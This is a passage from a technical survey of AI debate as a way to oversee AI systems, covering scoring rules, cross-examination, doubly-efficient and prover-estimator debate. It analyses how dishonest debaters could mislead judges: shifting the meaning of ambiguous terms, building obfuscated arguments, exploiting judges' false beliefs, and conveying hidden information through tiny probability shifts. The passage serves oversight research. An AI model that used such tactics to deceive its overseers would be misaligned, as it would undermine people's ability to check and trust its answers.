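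They repaired this with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which people get the highest expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The logarithmic rule pays a debater the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever turned out to be the case. The honest debater's expected lead over the dishonest one is then

0.98 · ln(0.98/0.9999) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ −0.020 + 0.106 = 0.086

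nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In 98 debates out of 100 the honest debater falls behind by 0.02, and in the other two gains 5.3. The repair therefore works only if training maximises the expected score, as Barnes and Christiano specified. If the higher scorer simply wins the debate, the dishonest debater is back to winning 98% of the time.

With such a lopsided lead, it takes about 300 debates before the average lead is twice its standard error. Under another proper scoring rule, which penalises the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, it would take about 790.

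The calculation assumes that somebody eventually learns whether the claim is true. In a debate this is usually the judge, and a proper scoring rule then rewards an accurate forecast of what the judge will say. If the judge makes a random error 5% of the time, a claim that is 98% likely to be true gets the verdict "true" with probability

0.98 · 0.95 + 0.02 · 0.05 = 0.932.

A debater who says 93.2% now outscores an honest one who says 98%, by about 0.036 nats on average. One can correct for this if the error is random and its rate is known. A systematic error is worse, because with the judge who believes that 91 is prime, a debater scores highest by saying that 91 is almost certainly prime. Proper scoring removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it can't add information that the judge lacks.

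### A debate with graded verdicts

The fullest test of graded verdicts comes from Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges answered questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read, while two people who had read the story defended rival answers and quoted short passages. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see, and either ended the debate or asked for another round. The judge's score was

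log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. At 90% confidence, another round is worth its price if it raises the judge's confidence by two percentage points. An unsure judge could thus buy more argument, which is a kind of replay with a fee.

Judges were right in 84% of debates between people, compared with 74% when they heard only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Their average score was −0.89 in the debates and −1.24 with the single expert, while flipping a coin at the start would have earned −1. Judges could choose to continue a debate, but a quarter of their wrong verdicts in debates came after a single round. Judges gave probabilities in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether doing so made them more accurate.

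Michael and colleagues hoped that probabilities would let a debate "fail gracefully". If the arguments became too complicated, the judge would stay near 50% and at least not be confidently wrong. But their reward scheme can give debaters a reason to prefer a confused judge. Each debater received log₂ of the judge's final probability on its own answer, so both received −1 if the judge stayed at 50%. If a clear debate left the judge at 90% for one side, the winner would receive −0.15 and the loser −3.32. A debater would have to expect to win about 73% of such debates to prefer them to debates that leave the judge at 50%. If the reward were the probability itself, the break-even point would be 50%.

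*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used that simpler reward for its main results. It also compared rewards based on the judge's probability, its logarithm and its log-odds. All three produced models that significantly outperformed one trained only on which of two speeches the judge rated higher. So the size of the judge's preference can be useful in training, and the choice of formula mostly affects how debaters learn to act when they expect to lose.

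### Whether the judge knows

Abstention and graded answers both rely on the judge recognizing when it doesn't know the answer. A judge who is wrongly sure that 91 is prime will never say "cannot tell" and will give a probability near 100%. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that even in ordinary classification, Chow's rule does poorly when the probabilities it uses are badly estimated.

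Debate makes this harder, because a debater can look for the errors that remain after the judge has abstained. Suppose a judge holds a fixed wrong opinion on 10% of leaves and recognises four fifths of them as doubtful. If it abstains on those, it is still confidently wrong on 2% of leaves. If these errors are scattered at random, 87% of arguments with 100 leaves contain at least one.

Debaters can also make the judge more confident than it should be. Li, Miao and colleagues gave JEV pairs of answers in which one was more elaborately written. Of its verdicts at 90% confidence or above, 1.5% were wrong when the more elaborate answer was the better one, compared with 7.9% when it was the worse one. A debater in training would soon learn to write elaborately. Human judges are not a safe alternative. Michael and colleagues found them overconfident when they felt surest, as did Rahman, Issaka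 and colleagues (2025) in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

AI judges also tend not to use the option. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had AI models referee a strategy exercise and offered them a "not sure" answer, which made no difference to the results. The amount of disagreement among the ratings of a four-judge panel also didn't predict which rulings were fragile. In Xu (2026), *Cherry-pick Override*, the judges could label the evidence on a factual claim as conflicting. The prompt included a detailed definition of the label, three examples and an instruction not to pick a side in such cases. Four AI judges still picked a side between 21.3% and 48.0% of the time on 150 claims with conflicting evidence. A panel of three judges was on average 96% confident in rejecting the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, although the evidence included a real exception for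 patients with lung disease.

When Xu asked two of these judges in a fresh session whether the evidence pointed both ways, they said yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side. A protocol could therefore ask about the evidence separately, before it asks for a verdict. Xu also had judges break the question down themselves. This reduced the errors but left many in place, and part of the gain came from judges who now called one-sided evidence conflicting.

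## Cross-examination: questioning separate copies of a debater

A judge can evaluate a leaf confidently and correctly but still pick the wrong winner when a phrase in the leaf meant something different earlier in the argument. Extra votes don't help because every judge reads the same misleading words, and letting the judge say "cannot tell" doesn't help because nothing looks unclear. Cross-examination addresses this problem by letting a debater question a saved copy of the opponent about what an earlier statement meant.

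### The iceberg

In OpenAI's 2019 physics debates, debaters who understood the problem well argued before judges who didn't. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading. They had first planned to compare the judges' answers after a debate with their answers before it and their answers after reading a single explanation. They switched to the 90% target because it was quicker to check and because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not just a measurable one.

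Once the researchers had limited each round to a narrow claim, ambiguity became a serious obstacle. A debater had 250 characters for a claim and everything supporting it, which left little room to define terms. One question was about an iceberg that floats in a tub of water and has a large air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

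"The iceberg" can mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and air weighs almost nothing, so the ice and air together displace almost the same amount as before. The ice alone displaces more because it sinks, but it only takes up room below the surface that the air used to fill, so the water in the tub doesn't rise.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | "Its displacement increases" | "If its displacement increases, the water spills over" |
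|---|---|---|
| Ice and air | False | True |
| Ice alone | True | False |

Neither meaning makes both subclaims true. But if the honest debater disputes the first subclaim, the dishonest one says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, and if the honest debater disputes the second, the dishonest one says that it means ice and air. The judge concentrates on the last round, where the disputed subclaim is true under the meaning the dishonest debater has just given. The honest debater can explain that the meaning has shifted, but this takes up much of the judge's attention, and Barnes and colleagues found that it didn't work reliably.

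Asking for a definition in advance would settle only this case. "Displacement" could also refer to displaced air, and "weight" has two reasonable meanings. A long argument contains more ambiguities than the judge has time to read about.

### Questioning a saved copy

The 2019 rules added cross-examination, which works as follows:

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the protocol saves a copy of the debater at that moment. With a language model, it is enough to run the same model again later with all subsequent messages removed.
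2. Later in the debate, the opponent picks one of these statements and writes a question about it, of up to 200 characters.
3. The copy answers, also in up to 200 characters. It has seen nothing that happened after the statement, so it doesn't know which subclaim is now in dispute.
4. The opponent may ask the question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

Cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the exchanges that a debater quotes. On Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, Barnes explained the underlying idea that a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant if asked right after writing it.

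In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copies whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers both ice and air or only ice. If they usually answer "only ice", the honest debater disputes the claim that the water spills over. If they usually answer "ice and air", the honest debater disputes the claim that the displacement increases. If the copies refuse to answer, the honest debater can rephrase the question and then quote the refusals as evidence of evasion.

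The dishonest debater's other option is to answer at random. Suppose each copy gives one answer with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. The chance that ten copies contradict each other at least once is

1 − p^10 − (1 − p)^10,

which is 99.8% when p is one half. When p is 90% it is only 65%, but then the debater has almost committed to the more common answer, and the honest debater can attack the subclaim which that answer makes false.

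Barnes told Filan that an earlier plan was to have debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless, because an opponent can steer the debate in too many directions. Saved copies commit debaters to their claims in much the same way, but the debaters only have to spell out the points that somebody asks about.

People can't be copied, so the OpenAI team devised two substitutes for copying. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer may restart the debate from the original statement, with the opponent committed to that answer. In the second, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. The questioned debater's partner later reads only the early part of the debate and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and wins the debate by correctly guessing which one came from the other partner. The team hadn't tested the second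 method, and a commenter on the write-up pointed out that a debater who expects to lose can call for the test and win half the time by guessing.

It is hard to say how much cross-examination improved the debates. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it seemed promising in several practical examples, but gave no accuracy figure to compare with the 90% target. Barnes later told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work, which was closer to fiddling with the rules and seeing what happened. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that for every physics question they had been studying, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument, meaning one with a flaw that neither side can locate. Cross-examination doesn't solve that problem, because a copy of the debater can't reveal where the flaw is if the debater doesn't know.

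### From PSPACE to NEXP

The theoretical case for cross-examination is clearer. Ordinary debate between players with unlimited computing power can settle problems in PSPACE, which can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. With cross-examination, debate can settle problems in NEXP, where every "yes" answer has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

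Barnes and colleagues illustrate the gain with a computation that runs for 2^n steps and uses more memory than the judge can read. The dishonest debater makes a false claim about how it ends. In the usual halving game, this debater would describe the memory at the start, middle and end, and the honest debater would dispute whichever half contains a mistake. But the judge can read only a short, vague description of the middle, and exponentially many exact states may fit it. Some of these states are consistent with the first half and others with the second, but none with both. This is a very large case of the iceberg problem, and the honest debater can't tell which half to dispute.

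The honest debater can get around this by questioning copies of the dishonest debater saved at the start of the debate. A typical question is "What is bit 12 of the memory at step 5,000?" Suppose that for every bit at every step, the copies give one answer more than half the time. The dishonest debater has then in effect written out the whole computation, so the honest debater can choose the faulty half each time. After n halvings, only one step is left, and it involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater accepts the copies' values, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If the dishonest debater changes one, the honest debater quotes an early copy that gave the other value.

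A proponent can similarly commit to an exponentially long proof that nobody writes down, which is how debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) likewise lists PSPACE for ordinary debate and NEXP for a protocol with two provers in which the verifier can check one prover's answers by questioning the other over a separate channel.

The argument assumes that the honest debater can predict how the opponent's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by making both debaters copies of the same model. The argument also requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that with realistic debaters, one can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters have the resources to verify. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, likewise lists obfuscated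 arguments as a problem that remains after cross-examination.

### A written computation with one disputed step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem for debaters with realistic computing power. They define cross-examination slightly more broadly. The debaters and the judge may question separate copies that can't communicate, and the judge doesn't have to read the whole transcript. For a computation of T steps, in which the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, their protocol is very simple:

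1. The proponent writes out the whole computation, including the oracle's answers.
2. The challenger names one step that is supposedly wrong, and the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step. The proponent wins if the step is correct, and the challenger wins if it isn't.

The honest side always wins. If the claim is true, an honest proponent writes out the correct computation, and every step passes the check. If the claim is false, at least one step must be wrong, because correct steps would have led to a different result. An honest challenger finds the wrong step by running the computation once.

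Up to constant factors, each debater needs time T · log T and the judge needs l · log T, where l is the length of a question to the oracle. The judge asks the oracle a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is. In the halving version, the judge needs S · log T, where S is the memory the computation uses, because the proponent describes the whole memory at each halving and the judge checks every description. With a million steps, 100,000 bits of memory and questions of 1,000 bits, the judge needs roughly 2 million operations in the halving version and 20,000 with cross-examination.

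No copy actually answers a question in this protocol. The proponent has already committed to everything by writing it down, and the saving comes from letting the judge skip most of it. This works only if the argument is short enough to write out. The proponent may also supply a proposed solution, such as a plan, and then write out the argument that it will work. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues do use copies in a different protocol, where the debaters jointly draw random numbers that neither of them controls.)

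The theorem depends on the judge being right about the disputed step. Suppose the proponent lists the numbers up to 100, marks each as prime or not, and counts the primes. A judge who believes that 91 is prime will accept a false total of 26 even if the challenger points to the right line. A dishonest challenger can also defeat a correct list by naming 91 at once, without the seven rounds needed to reach that line in the halving game.

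### Contradictions and false beliefs

Cross-examination about meaning gives the judge an easier task than deciding the original question. A judge who doesn't know what happens to the water in the tub can still see that "only ice" and "ice and air" are different answers. This removes errors due to ambiguity, including systematic ones that every judge would make. Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater who is clearly shown to have lied loses the debate.

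Cross-examination does nothing about a judge's false belief that the debater can defend consistently. If the judge thinks 91 is prime, every copy of the dishonest debater can say so, leaving no contradiction to quote. Asking a copy whether 7 × 13 is 91 might expose the mistake, because the judge can check the multiplication. There may be no such easy check when the false belief is about, for example, which studies are trustworthy.

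The judge can also be wrong about whether two answers conflict. Commenters on the write-up discussed the answers "dog" and "canine", which differ in wording but usually not in a way that matters. Limiting copies to "yes" or "no" makes answers easier to compare, but a dishonest debater could then ask a question so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest copies might well disagree.

A debater can mislead without any contradiction or false statement. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can choose accurate evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which isn't part of the question. They study a protocol in which the proponent reports a probability at every step. They prove that the proponent can convey information by shifting each report too slightly to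 affect the verdict, and that this information adds up over many rounds.

Their remedy is to let the challenger dispute the average shift over multiple recent rounds. Over 100 rounds, the judge can detect a steady shift one tenth as large as the smallest detectable in a single round, but has to check all 100. This addresses one specific strategy but not the general problem of selective evidence.

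### When an honest debater slips

Cross-examination can also hurt honest debaters, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose an honest model slips on 2% of its answers, independently each time. The chance of at least one slip in ten answers is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%.

The opponent may choose which answer to quote, so this is also the chance that one question produces a slip the opponent can quote. If the opponent asks about five different statements, ten times each, the chance rises to 64%. A judge who treats any contradiction as proof of dishonesty will often penalize an honest debater.

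The protocol could reduce this risk by showing the judge all ten answers and counting them as contradictory only if at least three disagree with the majority. An honest model with a 2% slip rate would then fail on a question less than 0.1% of the time. A dishonest model that answers at random, with equal probability, would still fail 89% of the time. A debater that gives the minority answer less often would usually pass, but its opponent would have a clear majority answer to attack. These figures assume that slips are independent, and an honest model may slip much more than 2% of the time on a question it finds confusing.

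Barnes and colleagues also worried about training. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree on an answer that the opponent can't predict, but the opponent is a copy of the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two players, all four of them copies of each other. Teammates lose if they play different moves, and they can't coordinate in secret. They thought the cross-examination game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. Training might therefore produce strange or unstable behaviour.

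### Tests with language models

Experiments with language models have tested parts of this idea, mostly outside debate. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one model questions another about a claim and then decides whether the claim is correct. The examiners, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, asked six or seven questions on average, often variants of the original claim that might draw out a different answer. They reached no clear decision on 9% to 15% of claims. The method looks for contradictions, and some false claims seemed to survive it because the examined model held many false beliefs that were consistent with each other.

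Finding a good question is difficult too. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that reads a model's explanation of an answer and writes follow-up questions that might expose an inconsistency. In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction and a Sikh guest hands out flyers. Asked who is giving, the model explains that the Jewish guest is giving items and the Sikh guest is giving information, then answers "the Sikh person". A useful follow-up question is whether donating items implies giving them.

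Villa and colleagues had people rate the questions written for 20 such answers. A question got top marks if it could reveal a contradiction and came with the correct expected answer. The best version of the system produced such a question in 45% of attempts. Another 30% of attempts failed to produce a complete question and expected answer, and the remaining 25% produced lower-rated questions. The best method that used only a language model got top marks 38% of the time. The models were much weaker than today's, so these figures probably understate what a current debater could do.

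Designers must also decide what to include in a saved copy. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tests models for deception by asking a complex question and then a simpler one that depends on the same fact. It keeps the model's intermediate reasoning out of the follow-up, because otherwise the test would measure whether the model corrects itself. Saving a debater's private notes would help an honest debater stay consistent, but it would also help a dishonest debater's copies agree on a hidden meaning unless the opponent could read the notes too.

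Recent debate experiments have mostly dealt with ambiguity in other ways or not addressed it. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a fixed statement, one true and one false, partly to stop the debaters from drifting towards the same position in different words. Elasky and colleagues distinguish the protocol they tested from the theoretical variants of debate. There seems to be no published experiment measuring how much saved copies improve a judge's accuracy in debates between language models.

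## Doubly-efficient debate: predicting how often judges will say yes

Careful people can disagree about whether a contract clause is clear or a study is badly designed, even when everyone agrees on what the words mean. The protocols so far treat such disagreement as error, and try to outvote it or steer around it. In the second half of their work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues make it part of the answer. The proponent predicts what share of judges would say yes to each question, and real judges come in only if the challenger disputes a prediction. ("Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge's side both get by with limited computing time. The dishonest debater may have as much as it likes.)

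### A probability for every step

The protocol treats a human answer as the result of drawing a person at random and asking them the question. A question such as "does this study have a clear flaw?" then has a probability of being answered yes, rather than a single answer. Developers already make this assumption when they train language models on human ratings.

Whether the claim under debate is true is also defined by probability. Suppose a procedure takes T steps, some of which involve asking a judge a question. Because judges differ, two runs of the procedure can end differently. A claim counts as true if at least two thirds of runs end in yes, and as false if fewer than one third do. The theorem doesn't cover claims in between.

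The debaters go through the procedure in order, and at each step:

1. The proponent states the probability p that the result of this step is yes, given the results already recorded.
2. The debaters each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two and drops any whole number from the sum.
3. If what remains is at most p, the step goes on record as a yes, and otherwise as a no.
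4. The challenger either lets the step stand or stops the debate.

If the challenger stops the debate, the judge's side asks many randomly drawn people the disputed question. The proponent wins if the share who say yes is close enough to p, and loses otherwise. If the disputed step is an ordinary calculation, the judge's side redoes it instead. If the challenger never stops the debate, the last recorded result decides it, and no one is asked anything.

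The two random numbers prevent either side from choosing the outcome. Suppose the proponent states a probability of 75% and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.55. They add up to 1.17, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.17, which is below 0.75, so the step is a yes. As long as one debater draws fairly, the remainder is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This works only if neither debater can see the other's number first, so the protocol gets the numbers from separate copies of the debaters, as in cross-examination.

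Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to search the literature, drop every study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the rest statistically. This plan is the procedure, and whether a study has a clear flaw is a question for judges. Suppose the proponent states that three quarters of people would find a flaw in one study, and the draw then excludes it. If the challenger objects, human raters answer the question, and the proponent wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

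In a variant of the protocol, the researcher supplies only the question about caffeine. The proponent also writes the plan, with a justification for each part, and the procedure first checks those justifications.

### Small shifts in many answers

A dishonest proponent could misstate every probability by an amount too small for anyone to detect. Whether this matters depends on how the procedure uses the answers.

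Suppose a procedure asks 1,000 people a question to which they would all say no, and the proponent overstates each person's chance of saying yes by 0.1 percentage points. If the procedure reports the average answer, the result moves by 0.1 points. If it reports whether the number of yes answers is even, the chance of "even" drops from 100% to 57%. In general, changing the probability of each of T answers by about 1/T can change the result by a large amount.

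Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to procedures that are *K-Lipschitz*. Write O for the real judge, O′ for any other judge, and M for the procedure. The condition is that for every input,

|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K · (largest difference between O and O′ on any question),

where the difference on a question is the difference between the two judges' probabilities of saying yes. So if no answer shifts by more than one percentage point, the result shifts by less than K points. A procedure that reports the answer of one randomly chosen person has a K of about 1. At the other extreme, K can be as large as the number of steps, up to a constant factor.

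They defend the restriction by arguing that it is almost meaningless to ask whether an even number of people said yes, because a mistake about one person reverses the answer. That is a fair defense for parity, which people rarely need to know, but a weaker one for the "all" rule, which they use constantly. Suppose a contract passes only if all 100 of its clauses are approved. It passes every time if every judge approves each clause, but only 37% of the time if 99% do. When judges always approve, this rule has a K of 100.

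### What the theorem guarantees

For a K-Lipschitz procedure with T steps and questions of length l, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the following, up to constant factors:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Questions to human judges | K² |
| Computing time for the judge's side | K² + l · log T |
| Computing time for an honest debater | K² · T · log T |

Completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5, so the honest side wins at least 60% of the time.

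These figures are close to one half mostly because of the random draws. Even if both debaters behave perfectly, a true claim may end in yes in only two thirds of runs, and the honest proponent loses the other third by chance. A dishonest challenger gains nothing by stopping the debate, because the check would almost certainly confirm the proponent's number.

The proof for false claims rests on a neat idea. The protocol has a precision setting D, equal to 150K rounded up. If an honest challenger lets every step stand, then almost certainly every probability the proponent stated was within 1/D of the truth. One can treat those stated probabilities as the answers of a slightly different judge. The Lipschitz condition then says that the result differs from the true one by less than K/D, which is at most 1/150. A false claim would have ended in yes less than a third of the time with the real judge,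 and two further terms allow for sampling mistakes:

1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

For a true claim the same reasoning gives (2/3 − 1/150) · (49/50)², or about 63%, which the theorem rounds down to 3/5.

With a majority vote over about 130 debates, the chance of a wrong outcome falls to 1%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced the code to other Lean users and called the theorem fairly simple and the paper a "baby step". The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked what the Lean statement meant by giving 3/5 for both completeness and soundness. Irving replied that these are the honest side's chances of winning and need only exceed one half. The paper defines soundness by the dishonest proponent's wins instead, so the same value appears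 there as 2/5.

The checked theorem differs slightly from the published one. In the code, the random draw is a fixed part of the protocol, so the debaters don't supply the numbers, and the challenger accepts or rejects each probability before the draw. The code's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, explains that the proof focuses on correctness and counts only questions to the judge as time. The Lipschitz condition is also defined for one particular input and judge, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. The numerical constants differ too, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones. The computer check therefore supports the theorem in general, but not the constants 150 and 192 in the published protocol.

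### Twenty million answers

In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise the result as needing only a constant number of human judgements. This is true in the sense that the number doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. The constant itself is enormous. When the challenger stops the debate, the published protocol collects

192 · D² · ln 100

answers to the disputed question. For K = 1, D is 150 and the formula gives 19.9 million.

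The number is large because the check is strict. The proponent loses if the stated probability differs from the observed share by 1/(4D) or more, which is 1/600 for K = 1. In the caffeine example, a proponent who states 75% wins only if the share of raters who see a flaw falls between about 74.83% and 75.17%. With 1,000 raters, an honest proponent whose 75% is exactly right would fail this test 91% of the time through sampling error alone.

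Having people answer every question in the procedure once takes at most T answers. With the published constants, debate requires less human work than this only if T is above 20 million times K². For a procedure with a billion steps, debate therefore saves work only if K is about 7 or less.

The proof uses many more answers than it needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the sampling error with a loose inequality, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with 3.3 million answers. They also chose a small D-related error to get round final figures. If D is 15K instead of 150K, the rest of the proof still works, with completeness 57.6% and soundness 46%, and a disputed step takes about 33,000 answers. Because the gap between completeness and soundness is smaller, a 1% chance of error requires roughly 400 debates instead of 130, but the worst-case total falls from 2.6 billion answers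 to 13 million, which is still far too many for one claim.

A fixed panel would require fewer human judgments. If the protocol defined the right answer as the view of 1,000 named people, each with a settled opinion on every question, the judge's side could learn the exact share of yes votes by asking each person once. But the proponent would have to predict the number of yes votes to within one, because 1/600 of the panel is less than two people.

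This demand on the debaters is a problem in the original version too. An honest proponent who predicts 74% when the true share is 75% loses to any challenger who stops at that step. The theorem lets the debaters sample the judge's answer distribution themselves, as often as they need. For K = 1 and a million steps, the proof has an honest debater draw about 80 million answers per step. In practice these would be a language model's guesses about what people would say, and if the model is slightly wrong about people, drawing more guesses won't correct the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that they may be assuming too much of AI systems here. They leave open whether an approximately correct model of the judge would be enough.

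During training, people answer questions only when a challenger stops the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the debate without people once training is over, and trusting the proponent's result unless the challenger objects.

### Correcting random errors inside the procedure

Random judge errors can be a problem in this protocol because the debaters reproduce them. Suppose a claim has 100 true leaves under the "all" rule, and the judge has a 1% random error. In the halving debate, an honest proponent wins 99% of the time, since the judge answers only one question. Here the proponent honestly states 99% for every leaf, and each leaf's answer is drawn with that probability, so on average one of the 100 comes out no. The procedure ends in yes in only 37% of runs, which is between one third and two thirds, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

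The remedy is to write repeated questions into the procedure. It can ask about each leaf several times and follow the majority. The additional answers are random draws by the debaters, so no person has to give them. Repetition also lowers K, because a small change in each answer rarely changes a clear majority. With a 1% random error on every leaf, and the published constants, the figures are:

| Answers per leaf | Runs that end in yes | K | Human answers for a disputed question |
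|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 63 | 80 billion |
| 3 | 97% | 12 | 3 billion |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2.4 | 120 million |

So the "all" rule is usable if judges mostly agree about each leaf. Where they are evenly split, repetition makes the procedure more fragile. If half of judges would answer yes to a question, taking the majority of 101 magnifies a small shift in that share about eight times.

### When most judges are wrong

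The protocol defines the right answer as the distribution of human answers. Suppose a study of caffeine is sound but uses an unusual statistical method, and three quarters of raters mistake the method for a flaw. The honest proponent has to state 75%. A proponent who states 5%, because hardly any expert would object, is right about the study but loses the debate. Collecting 20 million answers would only measure the raters' mistake more precisely.

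The result is no better with a judge who believes that 91 is prime. An honest proponent states that this judge will certainly call 91 prime, and the debate reliably concludes that there are 26 primes up to 100. Neither debater gains by steering towards the mistake, but only because the protocol now counts it as correct. The protocol accurately predicts what people would conclude if they worked through every step with their shared biases.

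For some questions, predicting how often judges will say yes is the right goal. Whether a contract is clear depends on its readers, so a forecast that a quarter of them will misunderstand a clause is more useful than a verdict that the clause is fine. This approach becomes a problem for questions whose answers don't depend on what people think.

A single probability also doesn't show why judges disagree. A probability of 75% could mean that three quarters of judges are certain there is a flaw and the rest are certain there is none, or that every judge is unsure but leans towards a flaw. More information might resolve the second case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might separate *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from real randomness, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the judge's lack of knowledge.

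The assumption of independent draws can also lead to a selection of studies that no rater would endorse. Suppose half of all raters regard any study without blinding as flawed (in a blinded trial, the participants don't know who got the caffeine), and the other half don't mind. If ten studies lack blinding, any one rater would keep all ten or drop all ten. The protocol draws a new rater for each study, so it usually keeps about five, and the chance that it treats all ten alike is 0.2%. A careful plan can avoid this by asking once whether a lack of blinding is a flaw and applying the answer to every study, but somebody has to notice in advance which questions share a cause of disagreement.

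Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that their theorem only partly deals with fallible judges, and they leave open the case of a judge who is wrong about some subset of questions. Under future work, their slides list the more worrying possibility that debaters may exploit questions people systematically get wrong. Later research addresses wrong answers on a limited subset of questions by requiring arguments that hold up despite them. Much of the theory since then has also returned to a judge with one fixed answer per question, as in Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and in the protocol of Li and colleagues.

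### Writing out the whole argument

The proponent also has to write out every step of the procedure. With 101 answers for each of 100 leaves, that means stating more than 10,000 probabilities. A language model can easily produce that much text, so length alone is not a major obstacle. It is harder to ensure that people could check the argument by reading all of it, given enough time and patience.

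A very capable AI system may reach correct conclusions that it can't support with such an argument. In the caffeine example, it might recognise a flawed study using patterns across thousands of papers, but be unable to put those patterns into words. The theorem gives no way to confirm that judgment. The 2018 version of debate could in principle handle arguments too long for anyone to write down, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether some intermediate model could let honest debaters work efficiently without a full written argument.

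## Prover-estimator debate: paying for errors found in probability estimates

A debate that follows one subclaim at a time needs no full written argument, but it lets a dishonest proponent hide a flaw where neither debater can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to address this problem, and corrected the protocol in July 2026. The challenger becomes an *estimator*, which says how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. The proponent becomes the *prover* and earns rewards by finding errors in those estimates.

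### A flaw that neither debater can find

If N is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long, the Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that N isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors. Nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them, and RSA encryption relies on this.

A dishonest proponent claims that N is prime. If N had factors, one of them would be no larger than the square root of N, so the proponent splits the numbers from 2 up to that root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these subclaims are true. Both debaters know that one is false, but neither knows which, so an honest challenger has to guess. The proponent then splits the chosen range into ten, and the challenger guesses again. After six rounds, the challenger has one chance in a million of still being in the range with the factor. A challenger who could reliably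 do better could factor N.

This is an *obfuscated argument*. The honest challenger knows that the conclusion is false but not which part of the argument to dispute. In the prime-counting debate, it always knew which half to dispute because it knew the correct counts.

Barnes and Christiano explain why a judge who rejects every argument in which the debaters can't say where the flaw would be would also reject honest arguments. For example, an honest proponent who says that N is not prime might prove, through a long series of lemmas, that the Miller–Rabin test is reliable. A dishonest challenger can reply that one of the lemmas must be wrong, though it can't tell which. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one side tells the judge that it probably has no flaw, and the other says that it probably has one. Any step the judge checks is always true in the honest argument and almost always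 true in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this pair would fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a proof is much easier than factoring N. They found examples without such a clue in the physics debates. The honest arguments there were also long, with around 30 steps when less than half of the tree had been written, and an error in any of many steps could invalidate them.

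They also gave a recipe for hiding a flaw in an argument written in formal logic, where "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on A. To defend A, the debater picks another uncertain statement B, calls the statement "if B then A" C, and asserts both C and "if C then A". Both are true if A is true, and exactly one is false if A is false. The debater can defend "if A then F" the same way. After 20 rounds there are about a million statements, of which one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

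### How the protocol works

The protocol has a fixed number of splits, d, and a number ρ that controls the rewards:

1. The prover says whether the claim is true, and the estimator states a probability p that it is. The protocol draws "true" with probability p, and the prover receives 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
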